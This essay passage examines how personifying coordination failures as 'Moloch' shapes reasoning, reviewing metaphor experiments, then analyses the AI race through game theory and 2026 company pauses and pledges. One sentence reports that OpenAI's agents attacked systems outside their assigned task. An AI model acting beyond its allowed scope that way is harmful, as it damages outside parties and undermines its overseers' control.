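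But these stories gave wishes to the animals, not to evolution. A child who concludes that giraffes grew long necks because they wanted them makes a different mistake from an adult who thinks evolution wanted giraffes to have long necks. A five-year-old may also believe the story, whereas readers of *An Alien God* know that Azathoth comes from horror fiction.

Better wording alone would not remove the problem. According to Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues (2014), students improve only modestly even after long courses on natural selection, and the misconceptions come from habits of thought that young children already have and find useful. *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation* (2016) lists misleading textbook language as one cause of difficulty, alongside religious objections. Some teachers would rather use these habits than try to correct them. Anat Zohar and Shlomit Ginossar argued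 in 1998 for lifting the taboo on anthropomorphic language in biology lessons.

### Will the market keep climbing?

Daily changes in share prices are close to random, so a rise today is almost no help in predicting tomorrow's change. In *Metaphors and the market*, Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006) tested whether a commentator's choice of verb could still make people expect a trend.

Students at Cornell University studied six days of movements in the Nasdaq share index and read a short comment on each day. Some read agent metaphors, which describe a price as if it moved by its own will, as in "the Nasdaq climbed higher". Others read object metaphors, which describe a price as if outside forces moved it, as in "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff", or comments with no metaphor. Some students saw the prices on a chart and others saw the same prices in a table. All of them then predicted where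 the index would close the next day, on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher).

Each figure below is the average forecast after a rising day minus the average forecast after a falling day. A larger figure means a stronger expectation that the trend would continue.

| Commentary | Prices on a chart | Prices in a table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
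| No metaphor | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Agent metaphors strengthened the expectation overall, though not by much. The wording accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in people's forecasts that other factors left unexplained. (Morris and colleagues report 64 participants, but their statistical tests have the form of tests on 108, so the size of the study is uncertain.)

Morris and colleagues think readers treated the index as something with a lasting goal. A simpler explanation is that readers took "climbed" as a hint that the commentator expected the index to keep rising. When Morris and colleagues asked what the commentator expected, the wording had a larger effect, about 13 percent. After they controlled for those answers, the effect on people's own forecasts disappeared. They reply that a hint should work equally well with a chart or a table, whereas agent metaphors worked better with a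 chart. But of their three questions, that difference was statistically reliable only for the one about what other listeners would expect. For people's own forecasts, it could easily have been due to chance, so the hint explanation remains possible.

Either explanation could apply to Moloch. Readers might expect a race to continue because they picture a being who wants it to, or because they assume that anyone who writes about a demon must be pessimistic. In both cases they would be slow to expect improvement when somebody changes the payoffs. Writers use Moloch for things that are getting worse, and the effect also appeared with bad news. When the comment came with a chart, the average forecast after a falling day was 3.22 if the comment used an agent metaphor and 3.95 if it used none, where 4 meant no change.

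Financial commentators use agent language more often for rises than for falls. Morris and colleagues studied 1,454 descriptions from a CNBC television programme in early 2000 and found that the share of agent metaphors went up with the day's gain, while the share of object metaphors went down.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiments on metaphor and policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, while the others read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the beast group and 56 percent of the virus group suggested enforcement, such as more police or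 longer sentences, rather than social reform. Only 15 of the 485 students said the metaphor was the part that had influenced them most.

The comparison is relevant to Moloch because a beast hunts, while a virus spreads by being copied and intends nothing. The group given the beast therefore read something like a villain story, and the group given the virus read something like a selection story. Their remedies differed as critics of figures like Moloch would predict.

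Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a similar difference when they changed only one word in the opening sentence, "beast" or "virus". The difference disappeared when people instead supplied a synonym for one of those words and then read a version without the metaphor. In another version, people chose what to investigate before giving advice, and 40 percent of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. Moving the metaphor to the last sentence removed that effect, which suggests that the metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what they read after it. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports that the metaphor still made a difference when people chose from a list of solutions.

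*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments in which people read that crime was a beast, a virus or "a problem". None showed an effect of the metaphor. In the largest, with 1,026 people, average scores on a scale from 0 (two reform measures) to 2 (two enforcement measures) were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word they saw.

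The dispute then depended on how to classify one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch schemes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, asked 242 new people to rate the policies and found that they now saw this one as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, readers given the beast metaphor in the large experiment by Steen and colleagues were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than those given the virus metaphor. Under the old count, they had been about 6 points less likely.

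The new ratings are a fair reason to change the count, but a result that reverses when one answer is reclassified is weak evidence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment that left out the disputed policy and asked people to choose between street patrols and better education.

| Version | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases, 2011 | 74% | 56% |
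| One metaphorical word, 2011 | 71% | 54% |
| Synonym task, no metaphor in the text, 2011 | 64% | 65% |
| Patrols or education only, 2015 | 61% | 53% |

The last difference is less than half the size of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky count it as a success because more answers than expected matched the metaphor, and chance alone would produce such a result about 4 percent of the time. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a probability of about 8 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold. In 2011 they described the effect of a metaphor as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but in this experiment the gap between the parties was 22 points, nearly three times the effect of the metaphor.

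A German version also gave a mixed result. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates. Among the 85 who clearly favoured one kind of measure, they found the expected difference using a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. When they followed the original study in including people who had suggested both kinds equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

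So a metaphor may shift the choice of remedy by a few points or not at all. The 18-point difference from 2011 is not a good estimate of the likely effect of reading about Moloch.

### Faces, guilt and blame

Participants in the crime experiments were not asked who was at fault, and preferring more police is different from blaming somebody. Experiments that personify a problem are more relevant to the feelings that Moloch might arouse.

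Ahn, Kim and Aggarwal reported in *Helping Fellow Beings* (2014) that people were more willing to go along with a good cause, such as saving energy, when the message seemed to come from the cause itself. They attributed this to the guilt people expected to feel if they refused. Moloch probably wouldn't have this effect, because he is portrayed as a demon who eats children, and hardly anyone would feel guilty about refusing him.

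Personifying a risk can make people more or less worried about it, depending on how powerful they feel. In *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?* (2011), Kim and McGill described skin cancer, among other risks, in more or less human terms. People led to feel powerless saw more risk in the humanlike version, while those led to feel powerful saw less. An AI researcher with no say over the race and a chief executive taking part in it might therefore react to Moloch in opposite ways.

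In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave people accounts of an accidental restaurant fire. Readers blamed a diner more, and thought she should pay more, if the account said she ignited a napkin than if it said the napkin ignited. The diner was a real agent in both accounts, so the experiment tested the effect of making her the subject of the sentence. A sentence with Moloch as its subject differs because Moloch can't be held financially liable.

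In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues told people about an AI system that had helped to make a picture. Describing the system as an agent rather than a tool changed how people divided responsibility among the humans involved. This finding may not apply to Moloch, because readers may well think that an AI system really does things but are unlikely to think that Moloch does.

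### Does it help that nobody believes in Moloch?

Describing a process as an agent can affect even readers who don't believe it is one. The students at Cornell presumably didn't think the Nasdaq could literally climb, but the verb still affected their forecasts. The effect on prediction is therefore the most likely to carry over to an openly fictional god like Moloch.

A metaphor may influence readers even when they notice it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that about 65 percent of people could recall whether crime had been described as a beast or a virus, and that the metaphor influenced them about as much as it influenced those who couldn't. But remembering a word is different from being told not to take it literally. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which people suppressed the literal meaning of a metaphor once they knew the language was figurative. In the German experiment,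 some people read that crime was *like* a beast or a virus, and their answers showed no effect of the comparison. Each of those groups had fewer than 30 people, so this is only weak evidence that flagging a comparison reduces its influence.

Moloch is an obvious personification, and Alexander tells readers outright that the system isn't an agent. Readers can easily miss the metaphor in a headline that says the market "climbed", because the verb is so ordinary. Someone who reads the whole essay may therefore be less likely to be misled than someone who reads the headline, but someone who hears only that "Moloch wants the labs to race" hasn't had Alexander's warning.

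A figure's character also affects what readers expect. In *The Intelligent Investor*, Benjamin Graham personified the stock market as Mr. Market, a manic-depressive salesman who calls every day and offers to trade at absurdly high or low prices. Morris and colleagues discuss him as a remedy for the mistake they had found, because an investor who pictures such a man won't expect today's mood to last. They did not test whether picturing him helps. Picturing evolution as Azathoth, a blind idiot, might similarly keep readers from expecting foresight. Moloch is less helpful, because he always offers the same deal, which suggests that he will keep offering it.

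The results on crime are harder to apply to coordination failures. People who picture crime as a beast can want the police to catch criminals. In the polluted lake example, nobody has broken a rule, so a reader who wants enforcement would first have to decide what to enforce, which might lead them to the charge on pollution.

### An experiment with the lake

The fish-farm story would make a good direct test because the correct answers are known. Researchers could write four versions of equal length, with the same prices and profits. One would be plain. Another would compare the farmers' incentives to a river running downhill, as Alexander does with civilizations. A third would say that Moloch wants the lake dirty, and the last would add Alexander's warning that Moloch is not really an agent. The river version would control for vividness because, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out, a plain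 word such as "problem" differs from "beast" in vividness as well as in meaning. If readers of the Moloch version gave fewer correct answers than readers of the plain version, but no fewer than readers of the river version, vivid writing would be the likely cause.

Each outcome needs its own questions.

- **Understanding:** How much does one farmer gain by switching off a filter while the others keep theirs on? The answer is $299 a month.
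- **Prediction:** What happens if filters fall to 90 cents a month and nobody makes an agreement? The farmers all run them, but a reader who thinks that something wants the lake dirty may expect the pollution to continue.
- **Blame:** How would you divide 100 points of responsibility among Steve, Mike, the other farmers and the government, with the option of giving some points to nobody?

Readers should also be asked to choose a remedy from a list that includes a pollution charge, new owners for the farms and a single ruler for the whole region. The number who choose the single ruler would show whether describing the problem as a hostile god makes people want a friendly god in charge.

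The experiment would need about 660 people for each version, or roughly 2,600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like the one between 61 and 53 percent in the 2015 crime study. Researchers should publish the questions and planned analysis beforehand to prevent later disputes over how to count answers.

Researchers should also retest the same people a month later, because readers may remember the demon after forgetting both the warning and the $299. To imitate how the name spreads, each reader could explain the story to someone who hasn't read it, and that second person could answer the questions.

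A test of the Azathoth figure could use a story about bacteria and antibiotics in three versions, one that names no agent, one about Mother Nature and one about a blind idiot god. Readers would first say whether selection could hold a resistant strain in reserve for a drug that nobody has used yet. It can't, and readers of the Azathoth version ought to get this right more often than readers of the Mother Nature version. Readers would then predict what happened when William Muir bred from all the hens in his most productive cages. The hens became peaceful, and if readers of the Azathoth version are the least likely to expect that, the figure has replaced one mistake with another.

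## Does blaming Moloch excuse the companies racing to build AI?

Moloch reached a wider public mostly through podcasts. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Liv Boeree*, a 2022 interview with the former professional poker player, includes about half an hour on Moloch. Boeree discussed it again in March 2023 in the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023). Later that month the institute's co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, organised an open letter that asked developers to pause work on the most powerful AI systems for six months. He then made the case for the pause on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, and the episode notes list *Meditations on Moloch* among the works mentioned.

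More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but it did not lead to a pause. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that tech executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This explanation is charitable because it suggests they might have stopped if their rivals had.

Boeree expected more of executives. According to an automated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum page *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, her 2023 talk called for wise leadership and cited Anthropic's safety policy as a promising start. Moloch sounded harder to resist in other presentations, such as Clearer Thinking's 2023 podcast episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all*.

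The worry that Moloch excuses companies comes from Alexander's essay, where he writes that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter". If that is true of AI companies, there is little point in criticising the people who run them, and an executive who would have raced anyway has an excuse. But Alexander was describing something narrower, such as a garment maker who sells at almost no profit and would go bankrupt if he paid his workers more. A few AI companies with billions of dollars from investors may have more freedom, unless the investors would leave as soon as a company slowed down.

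### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Alexander's line fits best if the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which haste pays whatever a rival does. They may instead be in a *stag hunt*. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. For Alder and Birch, the payoffs might look like this:

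| | Birch is careful | Birch is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | Alder 4, Birch 4 | Alder 0, Birch 3 |
| **Alder is hasty** | Alder 3, Birch 0 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

This is an assurance game, like the one between firms deciding whether to bribe, so each company prefers care if it is confident enough that the other will be careful. If Alder thinks that Birch will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* on average and haste is worth 2 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above two thirds.

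The more companies there are, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will be careful. Suppose a single hasty rival does as much damage as a hasty Birch, and Alder thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to be careful, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them are careful is about 73 percent, so Alder will be careful too. With four, the chance is about 66 percent, which is just too low for Alder to be careful.

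Which game the companies are in depends on how dangerous haste is and how much each company adds to the danger. Suppose that in the original prisoner's dilemma, the first company to be hasty also creates a risk of disaster that lowers each company's score by 2.5 points on average, and a second hasty company lowers it by only another 0.5. Against a careful rival, haste now scores 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 for care. Against a hasty rival, haste scores −2 instead of 1, and care scores −2.5 instead of 0. Each company now does best by matching its rival, which makes the game a stag hunt.

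If the second hasty company instead adds as much danger as the first, haste against a hasty rival is worth −4, and care is better whatever the rival does. Tegmark seems to have had something like this in mind when he said, as quoted by a reader of Madhav's summary in *The case for halting AI development*, that this "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". Someone who believed that would have no reason to speed up because a rival had. So an executive who says that AI may kill everyone, but that competition forces their company to race, must also believe that one more racer adds little danger or that their own company would race more safely than the rest.

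Executives may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Alder sees a stag hunt, but Birch thinks the risk is negligible and sees a prisoner's dilemma. Birch will be hasty, and Alder will expect this and be hasty as well. Promises between them won't help until Birch changes its mind or somebody changes Birch's payoffs.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has the harder structure. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy, including that each player does better by defecting whatever the others do and that nobody can easily enforce an agreement. He thinks AI meets all five, and that coordination will be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because developers' activities are harder to verify. He also doubts that repeated dealings will help, because threats of retaliation work only if players are patient, expect to keep playing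 and can see what the others do.

Part of Dasdan's evidence, in a paper he finished in December 2025, is that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize". Within nine months, both leading American developers had paused some of their work.

### The argument that nobody has to race

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, had already challenged the idea of a forced race in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She pointed out that people often hold back technologies that somebody could have profited from. Geneticists agreed to a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Scientists have mostly avoided cloning people, and American regulators prevented human trials of strep A vaccines for decades. She also objected that people use "arms race" for several different games, including some in which the winner dies along with everyone else.

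In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, and a sprint could break the ice. This person thinks it would be better to sprint first, because they would do it more carefully than Bob.

Her historical cases show that competition doesn't always decide what people build. They are weaker evidence about whether AI companies could stop, since few customers wanted human clones and no army needed them. Governments have found it much harder to give up weapons that their rivals might keep.

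Between 2020 and 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the company teams usually began racing to build AI, and that they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority themselves. Cooperation was rare without intervention from above, and players who signed agreements often deceived one another.

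This is weaker evidence for inevitability than it looks, because the findings come from three facilitators' recollections and the designers built the game around race-like conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves conclude that there is "no predetermined path" for AI.

A larger and more recent survey also had mixed results. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds and showed them one another's reasons between rounds. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. If organisations took no further precautions, the experts gave competition between developers or states a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years.

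But when Saeri and colleagues asked about a world with practical precautions, the experts put only five risks above 10 percent, and competition was no longer one of them. The panel evidently thought people could do something about the race. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the experts could have been wrong about both scenarios.

The experts gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose systems and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by asking who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Someone can be responsible in this sense without being to blame, as a fire brigade is responsible for putting out fires it didn't start. Still, the experts' view is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers have no choice,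 because nobody can be responsible in this sense for something they can't affect.

### Promises, pauses and offers in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The competitive pressure that Moloch personifies is supposed to rule out this kind of promise.

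Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The Edge Singapore reported that Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

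This is Alexander's argument without the personification. But Anthropic also concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected pressure, before keeping the promise had made it lose the race. A defender can say that this was more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break. But in a stag hunt, each company's willingness to be careful depends on how sure it is that the others will be careful too, and Anthropic had just given them less reason to be sure.

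Commenters on the LessWrong page *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether Anthropic's old promise was ever meant to hold if rivals carried on. Anthropic's own account seems to settle this, since it says the earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risks from its models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

If every company adopts a rule that it will pause only while it has a lead, none of them will pause when they are level, however dangerous the next step may be. Even a company with a lead can pause only briefly. Suppose Alder is three months ahead of Birch and a dangerous capability is close. Birch has no lead, so it doesn't pause. Alder can pause for at most three months before Birch catches up, and for less if it has to keep a significant lead.

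Anthropic's policy also contains a more hopeful rule. The company says it will follow stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July version of the policy still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A sensible stag hunter would follow the same rule, but if every company waits until it is confident about the others, no company will go first.

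Over the summer, companies slowed down on their own. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks after its agents attacked systems outside their assigned task. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after another incident. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

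No rival replaced OpenAI because of the first pause, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. But the pauses were short, and both companies had their own reasons to pause, since a developer whose agents break into other companies' computers may face lawsuits and lose customers. Nobody has tested whether a company could stop for a year and recover. The pauses do show that care can be the better choice for one company acting alone, which never happens in a prisoner's dilemma.

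Employees can also give companies a reason to slow down. In July, people working in the industry published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A company that needs scarce researchers has to consider how many it would lose by ignoring such a letter.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive used almost the same title for *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, and blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse. He proposed three steps, summarised in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, outside evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement that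 included authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express adds that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for the exemption because competition law might prevent rivals from coordinating. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

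Evaluators, like certificates for honest firms, could give companies in a stag hunt the confidence they need to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would help only if a bad report led to a penalty. Admitting evaluators also doesn't commit a company to any particular speed. Altman's quick reply shows that the first step was easy enough to match, but it doesn't show what the companies will do about the second.

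Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. He is right if each company's own caution is enough, in which case the others are worrying about a coordination problem that doesn't exist. But if individual caution falls short, a large developer that sees no common problem can keep the others racing.

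Governments were less encouraging. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China. Alberto concluded that the proposal wouldn't be adopted, but part of it was, in a weak form. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

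In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger from AI depends largely on its developers and the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He also proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. In February, Anthropic had said that it couldn't commit to the safest course alone. Both statements can be true, because a company without that option may still have many others, but together they make it hard to argue that Anthropic had no choice.

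### Explaining conduct and excusing it

The philosopher J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) distinguishes two ways of defending an act. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility.

AI companies have used both defences. Amodei offers a justification when he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. "Our rivals left us no choice" is an excuse. A company can't easily combine the two, because if it entered the race thinking the world would be safer with it near the front, its rivals didn't force it to enter. They may still have forced it to go faster than it wanted.

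Blaming Moloch does not by itself establish either defence. A historian can explain that a Victorian mill owner employed children because his competitors did, and still think he should have refused. Dasdan's paper contains a harmless modern example. He discloses that he wrote it with help from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and says this demonstrates the "structural pressure of adoption for efficiency". Perhaps it does, but he could still have chosen to write the paper more slowly without them.

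Pressure can excuse people, and English criminal law sets fairly clear limits on when it does. Duress may excuse someone who commits a crime because of a threat of death or serious injury, if a reasonable person would also have given in. The threat of losing money is not enough, and duress is never a defence to murder. It also doesn't usually protect someone who chose to join a violent gang and should have foreseen the threats. Building AI isn't a crime, so the comparison is imperfect. But AI executives mostly risk losing money or position, while the harm they warn about would fall on other people. Many of them also joined the race after hearing the warnings, some after giving warnings themselves.

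A stronger defence is that stopping would achieve nothing because somebody else would take over. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a rival will take the job and work on the weapons with much more enthusiasm. If only the consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons.

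If we set that objection aside and George takes the job to slow the work down, his defence depends on whether he does. If he works as fast as his rival would have, the laboratory gets the same weapons, and the only difference is that George earns the salary. Anthropic says it tries to build carefully and get companies to compete on safety, so its defence similarly depends on whether rivals copy its caution or mainly try to match its speed. Altman's promise on evaluators is some evidence that rivals copy its caution, but OpenAI and Anthropic's competition to release better models is evidence that they mainly try to match its speed.

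The replacement argument is also weakest for the leading companies. Alberto thinks that others will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, and if both stopped, nobody could immediately take their place. Stopping would achieve much less if only one did it, because the other is close behind. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. Otherwise, two companies could cause a disaster together and each excuse itself by truthfully saying that it would have happened anyway.

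Executives may also have reasons other than competition to build quickly. Quartz reports that in an essay in January Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake the "trap", and comments that the essay also served to position his company. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Clearer Thinking that anyone who controlled a superintelligence would be enormously powerful and that this might attract certain people, though he had no idea whether it attracted those who run AI companies. If it does, they would want to build quickly even without rivals, and competition would explain less of their conduct than they claim.

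### Who makes the rules of the race?

Unlike the fish farmers in Alexander's story, who have no influence over whether the government charges for pollution, large AI companies influence the rules for AI. If they use that influence to preserve the competitive pressure to race, that pressure is a weaker excuse for racing.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations reward some uses of technology and punish others. He doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. A slower race might well suit the leader, particularly one preparing to go public. That is a good reason to let someone else write the limits, but it isn't evidence against having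 them.

As with the factory owners and fire exits, a company that wants to be careful but fears its rivals should welcome a law that binds them all equally. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a partial test of this. It would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and it covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported it. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

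Opposing one bill doesn't prove that a company likes the race. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. A state law would also have done little about developers who stayed out of the American market. But a company that prefers national rules can help get them passed. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. If Congress takes up a bill like the one Amodei has outlined, lobbying records will show which companies try to strengthen it, which ask for exceptions, and which oppose it by citing competition with China.

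Two companies may therefore race equally fast and deserve different amounts of blame. One might support binding rules, publish what its evaluators find and accept limits that cost it money, while the other pays lobbyists to defeat the rules and then says it can't slow down without them. Both are in the kind of race that Moloch stands for, but only the first has much claim to be trapped in it.
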